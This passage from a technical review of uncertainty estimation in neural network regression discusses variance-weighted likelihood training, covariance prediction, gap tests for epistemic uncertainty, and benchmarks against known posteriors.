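Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}(x)$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta=0$ gives ordinary likelihood training, and setting $\beta=1$ makes each point's gradient on the mean proportional to its error. The recommended value of 0.5 reduces the hundredfold difference to tenfold. For any $\beta$, the average gradient on the variance is still zero where the variance equals the average squared error, so the variance output estimates the same quantity.

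The weighted loss fitted the sine curve without trouble. On 12 standard regression data sets, ordinary likelihood training had the best or tied-best prediction error on 5, the weighted loss on 7 with $\beta=0.5$ and on 9 with $\beta=1$, and plain squared error on all 12. The variances did not always improve with the means. In predicting depth from photographs, using $\beta=0.5$ lowered the error slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.5 to −7.5.

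### Keeping the mean of a plain network

Stirn and colleagues require the network's mean to be at least as accurate as that of a plain network trained by squared error, and they call a network that meets this requirement faithful. The plain network is the same network without the parts that serve only the variance. Two changes to the gradients guarantee faithfulness. The first multiplies the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, which cancels the division by that variance. The second stops the variance's gradient from changing any layers that the two outputs share. With the same random seed, the mean then receives exactly the same updates as in the plain network.

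The table gives the root-mean-square error on held-out data for four of their 11 data sets, with outcomes scaled to variance 1.

| Data set | Squared error only | Likelihood | Weighted, $\beta=0.5$ | Weighted, $\beta=1$ | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | 0.025 | 0.533 | 0.159 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Yacht | 0.023 | 0.657 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Boston Housing | 0.304 | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.335 | 0.304 |
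| Red wine | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.767 | 0.769 |

On the naval data, likelihood training made the error more than 20 times as large. But a faithful mean doesn't guarantee a good variance. On Boston Housing, the faithful network's held-out log-likelihood was −17.4, while the plain network with a constant variance of 1 scored −0.97. A few held-out points with far too small a predicted variance can cause a score as low as −17.4.

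### Overfitted variances

Such small variances have a general cause. If a flexible network passes exactly through one training outcome, it can lower the loss without limit by shrinking the variance there to zero. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, prove that the likelihood has no finite solution for sufficiently flexible functions, and that a penalty on only the mean or only the variance doesn't help. They minimise

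$$\rho\,\ell + (1-\rho)\big[\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + (1-\gamma)\lVert\phi\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss, $\theta$ are the weights of the mean network and $\phi$ those of a separate variance network. A small $\rho$ makes both functions nearly constant. With too little penalty on the mean, the network passes through the noise, and with too little on the variance, the error bars become spikes that copy the residuals. Good fits occupy a fairly narrow region between these extremes, and some of its borders are sharp, so a small change in the penalties can turn signal into noise. Their analysis reduces the search for good penalties from two dimensions to one.

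Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found that many older methods work well if training continues until the mean converges and the variances are then rescaled on held-out data. Without the rescaling, the variances shrink almost to zero. They also point out that the faithful method can fail when the mean depends only on the first input column and the noise only on the second. A network trained for the mean can discard the second column in its early layers, so a variance output attached to the last layer can't predict the noise.

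Their own method trains an ordinary network by squared error, freezes it, then uses held-out data to fit a small linear variance model to each hidden layer and averages the resulting Gaussians. For the internal energy of small molecules, this method had a negative log-likelihood of −3.46 (lower is better), against −2.93 for ordinary likelihood training and −2.32 for the faithful method. For polarisability, ordinary likelihood training gave a better mean and a better likelihood, so weighting points by their predicted variance sometimes helps.

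A variance fitted to held-out data includes epistemic error as well as noise. In the straight-line example, it would approach 0.41 at $x=2$. Adding an ensemble's epistemic variance of 0.16 would then count the epistemic error twice. Before comparing such a variance with a noise reference, one has to subtract the epistemic part, as Sluijterman and colleagues do for their noise estimate.

### Covariance between several outputs

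So far, each row of the covariance matrix has corresponded to a different input. A network with several outputs can also predict the covariance matrix of its output errors at a single input. With ten outputs, this matrix has 55 distinct entries, ten variances and 45 covariances. The data usually contain only one outcome vector per input, and *Structured Uncertainty Prediction Networks* (2018) stresses that real data offer no true covariance to learn from.

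The matrix must also be positive definite, so that every weighted sum of outputs has a positive variance. The usual way to ensure this is to let the network output a triangular factor $L$ and set $\Sigma = LL^\top$. For two outputs, three unrestricted numbers are enough:

$$L = \begin{bmatrix} e^{\ell_1} & 0 \\ \ell_2 & e^{\ell_3}\end{bmatrix}.$$

The values 0, 0.8 and −0.51 give two variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. *CalibTrack* (2026), a system that follows pedestrians across several cameras, predicts the covariance in this form with a separate small network, so that learning it can't disturb the predicted positions. *Covariance Prediction via Convex Optimization* (Barratt and Boyd, 2021) traces the idea to a 1996 proposal by Peter Williams, in which the network outputs the factor of the inverse covariance, so the loss requires no matrix inversion.

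Shukla, Salzmann and Alahi (2024), in *TIC-TAC*, link the covariance to the shape of the predicted mean. They imagine a small random error in the input and work out how it spreads to the outputs. The covariance is

$$\Sigma(x) = k_1(x)\,JJ^\top + k_2(x)\,T + k_3(x),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and the entry $T_{ij}$ is the trace of the product of the second-derivative matrices of outputs $i$ and $j$. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$ and an input error with variance 0.01, the first term is $36\times0.01=0.36$ and the second is 0.0002. The network learns the scalars $k_1$ and $k_2$, and a full matrix $k_3$ for noise unrelated to the slope. The first term resembles the Laplace covariance, but Laplace uses derivatives with respect to the weights and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

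To score the correlations, they hide one output at a time, predict it from the true values of the others using the covariance, and average the absolute errors. Suppose the network predicts 0 for both outputs, the true values are 1 and 0.9, both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8. Predicting each output from the other gives 0.72 and 0.8, with an average error of 0.19. A diagonal covariance leaves both predictions at 0, with an average error of 0.95. Multiplying the whole covariance by ten doesn't change the score, so the score tests correlations and relative variances but not overall scale.

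On simulated data with 4 to 20 outputs, the method's advantage over the others grew with the number of outputs. With 20 outputs, its log-likelihood was −39.7, against −67.2 for a full covariance without the derivative terms. It also had the best correlation score on 10 of 12 real data sets, but it did worse than the faithful method on the naval data, which has little noise. Locating 14 body joints in photographs takes 28 outputs, so the covariance has 406 distinct entries. On this task the method scored 5.23 and the ordinary full covariance 5.80, where lower is better. A network with a diagonal covariance scored 12.95, and one trained by squared error scored 8.22. Neither of these two networks can use the other joints to improve its prediction of a joint, so their scores are the errors of the predicted mean, which were more than 50% higher with likelihood training.

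These results have two weaknesses. In the simulation, only the variances changed with the input, while the covariances between outputs stayed constant, so the simulation didn't test whether a method can learn changing covariances. Shukla and colleagues also trained and scored on the same data, arguing that the likelihood doesn't overfit. That is hard to accept for large networks, given the later findings on shrinking variances.

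The method is also slow because of the second derivatives. Shukla, Shameem and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Covariance Estimation in Deep Heteroscedastic Regression*, replaced it with a cheaper one that gives the network a target covariance for every training point:

1. Find the nearest training inputs, ten for each output dimension.
2. Compute the covariance of their outcomes, giving closer neighbours more weight.
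3. Train the mean by squared error, and train the square root of the predicted covariance to match the square root of this target.

The covariance no longer affects the mean's gradient. With 32 simulated outputs, the new method took about 5 milliseconds and 0.3 gigabytes, while the derivative method took almost 2 seconds and 22 gigabytes. The new method had the better likelihood on 8 of 12 real data sets. It did worse on body joints, where the best results came from starting with the new method and then switching to likelihood training with the derivative formula.

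The target covariance is biased because neighbouring outcomes also differ when the function changes between them. If the function has a slope of 5 and the neighbours' inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, this adds 0.25 to the variance. A good match between the network's covariance and its targets therefore doesn't show that either equals the noise covariance.

### References for a noise covariance

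The simplest reference is a constant covariance. For one output, *Variational Variance* (2020) describes training the network by squared error, then setting the noise variance to the average squared residual. For several outputs, the constant is the covariance matrix of the residuals. If the network's predicted covariance gives a lower held-out likelihood than this constant, the network has learned nothing useful about how the noise varies.

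A Gaussian process with input-dependent noise is a stronger reference. Goldberg, Williams and Bishop introduced one in 1997 that models the logarithm of the noise variance with a second Gaussian process. The covariance formula stays the same except that a diagonal matrix of noise variances replaces $\sigma^2I$. One can then compare the network's $\sigma^2(x)$ with the fitted noise function. The noise function has no closed-form posterior, so the method needs sampling or a further approximation. Wong-Toi and colleagues show that their penalised fit gives the most probable functions under similar priors on the mean and the precision, so this process is the natural counterpart of a regularised mean-variance network.

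Errors in the noise variance also cause errors in the epistemic covariance. In the earlier example with training inputs 0 and 2, raising the noise variance at 2 from 0.1 to 1 increases the epistemic variance at 1.5 from 0.249 to 0.546. He and colleagues show that, if the noise variances are fixed, dividing each outcome and prediction by its noise standard deviation restores the constant-noise case, so their corrected ensemble can still be interpreted as a set of posterior samples.

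When the network has several outputs, its covariance can be checked against a multi-output Gaussian process. In the simplest form, the prior covariance between output $a$ at $x$ and output $b$ at $x'$ is $k(x,x')B_{ab}$, and the noise at each input has covariance matrix $R$. With 500 inputs and ten outputs, the matrix to factorise has 5,000 rows. The network's covariance corresponds to $R$, not $B$, which describes how the functions vary together. If two outputs have independent noise of variance 0.1 and the mean misses a shared part of both functions that also has variance 0.1, the residuals have a correlation of 0.5 even though the noise is uncorrelated.

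Only simulated data with a known noise covariance allow a direct check of every entry. Such simulations work best when they keep the real inputs and let both the variances and the correlations change with them. Stirn and colleagues instead added noise with a known pattern to images, trained one network on the clean images and another on the noisy ones, and recovered the pattern by subtracting the first network's variance from the second's. Repeated measurements can replace the clean and noisy outcomes if one network trains on the raw values and the other on their averages. An average of $r$ measurements still contains $1/r$ of the noise variance, so with three repeats the difference is only two thirds of the noise variance.

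### Warning signs

Several symptoms suggest that a predicted covariance describes something other than noise:

- The mean is less accurate on held-out data than that of the same network trained by squared error.
- Where the predicted variance is large, neighbouring residuals have the same sign. Independent noise would scatter them on both sides, so the variance is covering for a poor fit.
- The variance is large at an isolated training point that the mean misses. Stirn and colleagues saw this with ordinary likelihood training, and it is easy to mistake for epistemic uncertainty.
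- Predicted variances at the training points are far smaller than squared errors on held-out data.
- The variance keeps changing with the network's size, the penalties or the random start. The noise in the data depends on none of these.
- Correlations between outputs weaken when the mean improves, which means that they came partly from errors the outputs shared.

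## Testing the uncertainty in gaps between the data and far from them

Residuals can be computed only where there are measurements, so they can't show how uncertain a network should be in gaps between the data or outside their range. The epistemic variance should be largest in these regions, and methods that give similar results near the data often differ most there.

### The gap test

In the gap test, you withhold a region in the middle of the data, fit the model to the rest and check whether the epistemic variance rises in that region. In the earlier Gaussian process example with training inputs 0 and 2, the variance is 0.09 at either input and 0.40 halfway between them. Foong and colleagues devised a version of the test for tables with many columns. The steps below add a Gaussian process as the reference.

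1. Sort the rows by one input column and set aside the middle third as the gap.
2. From the remaining rows, set aside a random tenth for tuning and another tenth for comparison.
3. Train the network on the rest, and fit the Gaussian process to the same rows.
4. For each method, divide the average variance of $f$ in the gap by the average variance on the comparison rows, leaving out the noise both times.
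5. Repeat for every column and compare the network's ratios with those of the Gaussian process.

The ratio is more informative than the variance in the gap alone, because a method that gives a large variance everywhere also gives one in the gap.

### Three ways to approximate a network's posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior over the weights. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. Each iteration gives the particle a random push and follows its motion in many small steps, using the gradient over all the training data. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the finite step size. If run long enough, HMC samples from the exact posterior.

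HMC takes an enormous amount of computation for large networks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised chips to run it on an image classifier. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient steps, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Chains from different starting points mostly agreed in their predictions but not in all of their weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined the same samples and found that the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8% on some corrupted images. HMC is therefore a less certain standard for large networks than for small ones, where it is nearly exact.

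Mean-field variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, together called $q$, and adjusts the means and variances to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises moving away from the prior. If the true posterior is Gaussian, the best variance for each weight is one over the corresponding diagonal entry of the precision matrix. For the earlier line with an uncertain intercept and slope, this gives exactly the diagonal approximation, including its errors.

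Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during both training and prediction. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that training this way with weight decay resembles variational inference. One weakness is that the variance of the predictions can stay the same however much data there is, unless the user lowers the dropout rate. For example, if a model has a single weight, the dropout rate is 0.1 and the data lie on the line $y=2x$, the weight with the smallest average squared error is 2. The predictions then have mean $1.8x$ and variance $0.36x^2$ for any number of measurements.

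### Why the variance may be unable to rise

Foong and colleagues proved that one common kind of approximation cannot pass the gap test. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, $\psi(a)=\max(0,a)$, and fixed input weights:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)+b, \qquad a_i(x)=u_i^\top x+v_i .$$

If the output weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ are independent, their variances add without any covariance terms:

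$$\operatorname{Var}f(x)=\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(w_i)\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(b).$$

The function $\psi(a)^2$ is zero for negative $a$ and $a^2$ for positive $a$. Its slope never decreases, so it is convex. It stays convex when $a$ is a linear function of $x$, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex. The variance is therefore convex in $x$, so at any point on the line segment between inputs $p$ and $q$ it can't exceed the larger of $\operatorname{Var}f(p)$ and $\operatorname{Var}f(q)$. If the variance is 0.01 at two clusters of data, it is at most 0.01 everywhere between them.

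*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) extends the result, with the same proof, to dropout in a network with one hidden layer, provided the inputs are never switched off. When the input weights are also independent Gaussians, the variance at a point between two others can't exceed the sum of the variances at those two. This weaker bound holds only on certain lines, such as those through the origin. Better optimisation or a different prior can't remove either limit, because both follow from the form of the approximation.

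### What correlated weights add

A network with two hidden units shows how correlations produce uncertainty in a gap. Let

$$f(x)=w_1\,\psi(x)+w_2\,\psi(x-1),$$

with a prior variance of 1 on each weight. The function is always zero at $x=0$. Suppose we measure it at $x=2$ with noise variance 0.01. Since $f(2)=2w_1+w_2$, the measurement fixes this combination of the weights and leaves $f(1)=w_1$ fairly free. If $w_1$ rises by 0.4, $w_2$ must fall by about 0.8, so the two weights have a posterior correlation of −0.99.

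| Method | Variance of $f(1)$, in the gap | Variance of $f(2)$, at the data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.0025 | 0.020 |

With independent weights, the standard deviation in the gap is a ninth of the correct value, and the variance at the measurement is twice the correct value. Without the correlation, any variance in $w_1$ would worsen the fit at $x=2$, so the optimiser removes almost all of it.

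Foong and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on one-dimensional data to confirm that independence was responsible. Two had independent output weights, one with fixed input weights and the other with independent input weights, and both had a convex variance. The third had fixed input weights but a full covariance matrix for the output weights, and its variance rose in the gap.

### The 2019 experiments

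Foong and colleagues then tested several methods on a noisy sine wave with two clusters of inputs, using a tanh network with 50 hidden units. HMC and linearised Laplace gave narrow error bars at the data and wide ones in the gap between the clusters. Mean-field inference gave error bars about as wide in the gap as at the data. Since HMC used the same model, this shows that the approximation was at fault.

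They also ran tests on nine regression data sets from the public UCI repository, removing the middle third of each column in turn. The table gives the average log-likelihood (higher is better) for two of them, the energy use of buildings and the condition of a ship's propulsion plant. MAP is the ordinary trained network with constant noise. All networks have one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap | Naval, random split | Naval, gap |
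|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | −1.1 | −104.5 | 5.5 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field | −0.8 | −100.2 | 5.8 | −385.3 |
| Variational, full covariance | −1.8 | −9.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.8 | −14.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.8 | −6.5 | 6.4 | −15.7 |

Mean-field inference shows no sign of a problem on the random splits. In the gaps it lost about a hundred nats (units of natural log-likelihood) on one data set and nearly four hundred on the naval data set. If its error bars in the naval gaps were as wide as on the random splits, that score would imply typical errors of 28 predicted standard deviations. Linearised Laplace avoided the worst failures, but by the same calculation its errors were still nearly seven standard deviations. The two methods that scored best on the naval gaps did much worse on the random splits, which suggests that their error bars were too wide everywhere.

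The test distinguishes between methods only where the function in the gap differs from the network's extrapolation. On three of the other data sets, the MAP network did about as well as the Bayesian methods.

### Deeper and wider networks

The convexity proof applies to networks with one hidden layer. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers and enough units, mean-field Gaussians and dropout can produce any continuous mean and variance. Their proof covers the variance at each input but not the covariance between inputs.

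On data with two clusters, mean-field inference and dropout often gave standard deviations in the gap about ten times smaller than those of the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network, and extra depth didn't help. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) agreed closely with the Gaussian process for networks with one and two layers. Training removed the uncertainty in the gap even when the optimiser started from weights that already had the right variance, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the underestimate.

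Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, are more optimistic. They note that the bound for one hidden layer weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, the variance in the middle of a region could be 1,024 times the average at its corners. They also trained a mean-field network with three hidden layers that showed extra uncertainty in a gap, although less than HMC did. They tried a range of weightings between prior and data to get this result, so it shows what is possible more than what ordinary training gives.

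Mean-field approximations can get worse as networks get wider. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that with tanh and other odd activation functions, the best mean-field approximation approaches the prior as the width grows. Its total divergence from the prior stays below a fixed limit however many weights there are, so the effect of that divergence on the function shrinks as the network widens. With two measurements of −1 and 1, networks of more than 1,000 units predicted values within about 0.01 of the prior mean. Such a network has a large variance both in the gap and at the data, so the test needs a ratio. The theorem doesn't hold for ReLU networks, though they can underfit too.

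*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) repeated the test on five UCI data sets with a two-layer network, and MAP and variational inference again failed on the naval data. For the Laplace approximation, *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) found that using a full covariance over some of the weights kept more uncertainty in a gap than either using a diagonal covariance over all the weights or treating only the last layer. The larger-scale evidence comes from classification, where Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles were closer to HMC than mean-field inference was.

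Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) measured the epistemic uncertainty directly in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*. The table shows the percentage change in this uncertainty from held-out rows outside the gap to rows inside it, for six columns of three UCI data sets. The table's last column counts the rises of more than one standard deviation.

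| Method | Yacht: Froude number | Concrete: cement | Concrete: superplasticiser | Boston: rooms | Boston: low-status share | Boston: pupil-teacher ratio | Clear rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 72 | 76 | 119 | −16 | −2 | 18 | 4 |
| Deep ensemble | 27 | 121 | 163 | −6 | 19 | 40 | 5 |
| Neural linear model | 24 | −6 | 5 | −7 | −6 | −4 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −52 | 7 | 12 | −16 | −12 | −5 | 2 |
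| Mean-field | −10 | −18 | 11 | −14 | −32 | 20 | 1 |
| SNGP (explained below) | 38 | −6 | −3 | −11 | −6 | −7 | 0 |

The Gaussian process's uncertainty did not rise in the gap for two of the six columns. Removing the middle of one column doesn't always leave a real gap, because the withheld rows may resemble training rows in every other column, or the function may hardly depend on that column. A network whose uncertainty doesn't rise there either hasn't failed the test. On the concrete data, where the Gaussian process's uncertainty nearly doubled on average, the ensemble agreed with it and most other methods did not.

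The neural linear model fails even though its output weights have a full covariance matrix. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to its features. Weight decay discourages features that vary in the gap, because they increase the penalty without improving the fit, and without such features no choice of output weights can make the prediction vary there. Removing the weight decay helped only for some random starts. Held-out likelihood didn't reveal the difference, since two models scored almost the same when only one was uncertain in the gap. Thakur and colleagues' remedy trains several output layers on shared features and penalises them for having similar slopes. Uncertainty then rose clearly in the gap for five of the six columns, but on the superplasticiser gap the method's prediction error was 10.1, compared with 8.0 for the Gaussian process.

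### Far from the data

A stationary kernel, such as the squared exponential, depends only on the difference between two inputs. Far from the data, a Gaussian process with such a kernel returns to its prior mean and, as the earlier example showed, to its prior variance.

ReLU networks behave differently far from the data, where the variance can keep growing or be exactly zero. The two-unit example is a last-layer model, meaning that only its output weights are uncertain. Both units are on for every $x$ above 1, and their outputs grow linearly with $x$. The standard deviation of $f$ under the exact posterior therefore grows too, from 0.1 at $x=2$ to 3.6 at $x=10$ and 8.1 at $x=20$. Both units are off for every $x$ below 0, so the variance is exactly zero at $x=-10$ and at $x=-1{,}000$. With tanh units, the outputs level off, so the last-layer variance does too, at a value that depends on the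 trained features.

Linearised Laplace applied to all the weights of a ReLU network behaves similarly, because the gradients also grow linearly. Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* that this can mislead a search that takes its next measurement where the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is highest. Both grow without limit, so the search keeps choosing points further away. They recommend setting bounds on the inputs and spreading the first measurements evenly within them.

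Neither rule is automatically right, because the data don't determine the function's values far from them. If the true function is $y=2x$ and the training inputs lie between 0 and 2, a squared-exponential process with prior variance 1 predicts 0 ± 1 at $x=20$, where the true value is 40. If the true function is a sine wave, a standard deviation of 8.1 at that input is much too large. A network's exact posterior isn't a reliable reference here either. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC made worse predictions than deep ensembles on corrupted images, and worse predictions than a single ordinary network on the most severe corruptions.

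For a fair comparison, the reference Gaussian process needs a kernel that extrapolates the way we expect the function to. For example, adding a linear term $xx'$ to the squared exponential gives a variance that grows like that of a ReLU network. Holding out the rows with the lowest and highest values in an input column, instead of the middle ones, then tests both models at moderate distances from the training data, but not beyond the range of the measurements.

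### Feature collapse and spectral normalisation

How far a point is from the data also depends on how one measures distance. Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022), in *NOMU*, require a method's uncertainty to grow with distance from the data, but note that the right measure is often not obvious. For recognising facial expressions, a new background colour should matter less than a change around the eyes and mouth, even if the new background alters many more pixels. They want the model to learn from the data which changes matter more.

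Deep kernel learning applies a Gaussian process to a network's features. The kernel is $k(h(x),h(x'))$, where $h$ is the network, and training fits the network's weights and the hyperparameters together, usually by maximizing the marginal likelihood. A risk is feature collapse, in which the network maps very different inputs to nearly the same features. The complexity term of the marginal likelihood encourages collapse, because the determinant of the covariance matrix is smaller when the training points are strongly correlated.

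Suppose there are two input columns and one training point at $(0,0)$, with length-scale 1, signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. If the network has learned to ignore the second column, the variance at $(0,4)$ is 0.09, the same as at the training point. A Gaussian process on the raw inputs would give almost exactly 1. Ignoring the column is correct if it is irrelevant, but if it never varied in the training data, those data provide no evidence about whether it matters.

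SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process of Liu and colleagues, limits how far features can collapse. It uses residual layers, which add a correction to their input: $h(x)=x+g(x)$. Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix so that its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, stays below a chosen limit. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $c<1$, the triangle inequality gives

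$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

With $c=0.5$ and one such layer, the points $(0,0)$ and $(0,4)$ stay at least 2 apart, and the variance at the second is at least 0.98. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten layers the distance could shrink to 0.004, and the variance would again be 0.09. The theorem doesn't establish whether real networks come close to this worst case.

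SNGP's output layer approximates a squared-exponential Gaussian process with a fixed set of random cosine functions, so its variance is bounded, while a ReLU layer's variance grows without limit. The approximation needs many cosines to be accurate. In a one-dimensional test by Thakur and colleagues, the variance didn't grow properly with distance from the data, and in the table above, SNGP's uncertainty didn't clearly rise in any gap.

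Related methods do better at recognising unfamiliar inputs in classification. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several that use distances between features, including the deep-kernel method DUE, among the best, even though they need little compute. For regression, one can check for collapse directly by taking a training row, moving one column well outside its range while holding the others fixed, and plotting the variance. If the variance hardly changes, the model treats that column as irrelevant. A Gaussian process with a separate length-scale for each column may do the same, but the assumption is visible in its fitted length-scale, whereas in a deep kernel it is hidden in the weights.

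## Testing the variances against a known posterior

The gap test shows whether a variance rises between the data points, but not whether it rises by the right amount. A Gaussian process fitted to the same rows isn't a reliable reference, because its kernel may be wrong. If we instead simulate outcomes from a function drawn from a prior we choose, we can compute the posterior variance at every input and compare each method's variance with it.

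### Building the test

Wizgall and colleagues combine real inputs with simulated outcomes:

1. Take the input columns of a real data set, discard the outcomes and set some rows aside for evaluation.
2. Choose a prior over functions and rescale it so that a typical draw has a standard deviation of 1 over the evaluation rows.
3. Draw one function from the prior and add Gaussian noise of known variance to its values at the training rows.
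4. Condition the same prior on these noisy values, with the noise variances fixed at their true values, and store 1,000 draws from the posterior.
5. Train each method on the same noisy values and compare its variances at the evaluation rows with the variance of the draws.

The posterior is correct because steps 3 and 4 use the same prior, which makes the hidden function one more draw from the posterior, whatever the prior's hyperparameters are. Only a programming error or a sampler that hasn't converged could make it wrong. To rule these out, Wizgall and colleagues measured how often the 90% posterior intervals contained the hidden function, which was 90% of the time for every kind of prior. A program that sampled from the prior without using the data would pass this check too, so they also confirmed that the posterior mean follows the hidden function closely.

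They used the inputs of 13 public data sets with 4 to 21 columns, and trained on between 336 and 4,771 rows. The functions came from three families of priors:

- Gaussian processes, with a kernel for each data set fitted to its real outcomes. The posterior is exact.
- Sums of 200 regression trees, which give functions that are constant in patches and jump between them.
- Bayesian neural networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. A form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the posterior.

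The noise was constant, rose smoothly in one direction, was high in two separate regions, or jumped at a boundary. Its average variance was between 0.21 and 0.42 times the variance of a typical function. The last factor was data coverage. Rows were sorted by distance from the centre of the data into five shells of equal size. The training rows came equally from all five shells in one scenario and only from the inner four in the other, which left about a fifth of the evaluation rows beyond the training data. Thirteen data sets, three priors, four noise patterns and two coverage scenarios make 312 tasks, or 3,120 runs with ten random seeds each.

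### Posterior risk

The obvious target for a method's epistemic variance is the posterior variance, but the method's prediction may also be off. Let $m(x)$ and $v(x)$ be the mean and variance of $f(x)$ under the correct posterior, $\sigma^2(x)$ the noise variance and $\hat f(x)$ the method's prediction. The expected squared error on a new outcome, which Wizgall and colleagues call the posterior risk, is

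$$R(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \underbrace{v(x) + \big(\hat f(x)-m(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The deployment gap is the squared difference between the method's prediction and the posterior mean. A wrong prior, a network that is too small, or training that stops too soon can make it large.

A method can therefore report the exact posterior variance and still understate its error. In the straight-line example, $f(2)$ has a posterior variance of 0.16. Suppose the posterior mean is 4 and a network predicts 4.4 with a reported variance of 0.16. Its expected squared error is $0.16+0.4^2=0.32$, twice the reported variance, and its 95% interval has an 83% probability of containing $f(2)$. If the network predicts 4.8, the probability falls to 48%.

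Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which a deep ensemble makes this mistake. The true function oscillates fast at small inputs, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth at large inputs, where there is a lot. Regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations. Because they all missed the oscillations in the same way, the epistemic estimate stayed low in that region, and the misfit was wrongly included as noise in their variance outputs. This would make more data seem useless there.

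The actual squared error, $(\hat f(x)-f(x))^2$, can also be computed because the function is known, but it is a very noisy target for scoring a variance. It can be close to zero by luck in a region without data. Even when the prediction is the posterior mean, an input with a quarter of another's posterior variance has the larger squared error about 30% of the time, if the two errors are independent.

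### Seventeen methods compared

Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods based on Bayesian linear regression, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. They tuned each method separately for every task, using the likelihood of held-out outcomes under its total variance. This criterion doesn't measure whether a method splits that variance correctly between noise and epistemic uncertainty.

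The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the method orders the inputs by uncertainty exactly as the reference does and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Averaged over tasks, the correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. For the noise variance it ranged from 0.42 to 0.86, so the inputs were easier to rank by noise.

VLGP and SNGP did best on both counts. VLGP is a sparse Gaussian process in which a second process models the logarithm of the noise variance. SNGP is the network described earlier that limits feature collapse, and Wizgall and colleagues added an output for the noise variance to it. An exact Gaussian process was also in the top three for epistemic uncertainty under every prior. It used the same type of kernel on every data set, rather than the kernel that had generated the data. Deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process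 on learned features but doesn't limit collapse, reached 0.38, compared with 0.65 for SNGP.

The two worst methods are DEUP and evidential regression. DEUP trains a second network to predict the first network's squared errors on held-out data, then subtracts one constant for the noise. When the noise varies with the input, the resulting estimates rank inputs partly by noise. Evidential regression trains a single network to output a distribution over the mean and variance, but its likelihood doesn't determine how to split the total variance between noise and uncertainty about the mean, as explained below.

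Laplace, FSP-Laplace, deep ensembles and dropout all fell between these extremes. The neural network methods had an average rank of 9 to 10 out of 17, against 4 to 5 for the Gaussian process methods. Two features of the setup limit what follows from this:

- Both Laplace methods treated only the last layer as uncertain, so the result says little about the full linearised covariance.
- The ensembles had ten members, while dropout used 128 random passes and Laplace 256 samples. Wizgall and colleagues estimate that with ten members, sampling noise alone limits the rank correlation to about 0.7, compared with 0.97 for 128.

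Every method's epistemic estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than the posterior risk, and followed the actual squared errors only weakly. This is expected because an ensemble or a Laplace approximation measures how much plausible functions differ, which doesn't include any bias they all share. A method that could estimate the deployment gap and its sign could correct its prediction and remove the gap. DEUP tries to learn the size of the error directly, but the noise in single outcomes makes this hard.

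The ranking of methods on epistemic uncertainty was fairly stable. The average rank correlation was about 0.7 between tasks with different priors, and above 0.9 between noise patterns and between coverage scenarios. Methods ranked better when the prior resembled their own. Trees had an average rank of 9.0 when trees had generated the functions and 12.8 otherwise, while Gaussian processes and neural networks improved by less than one rank each.

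### Spectral normalisation

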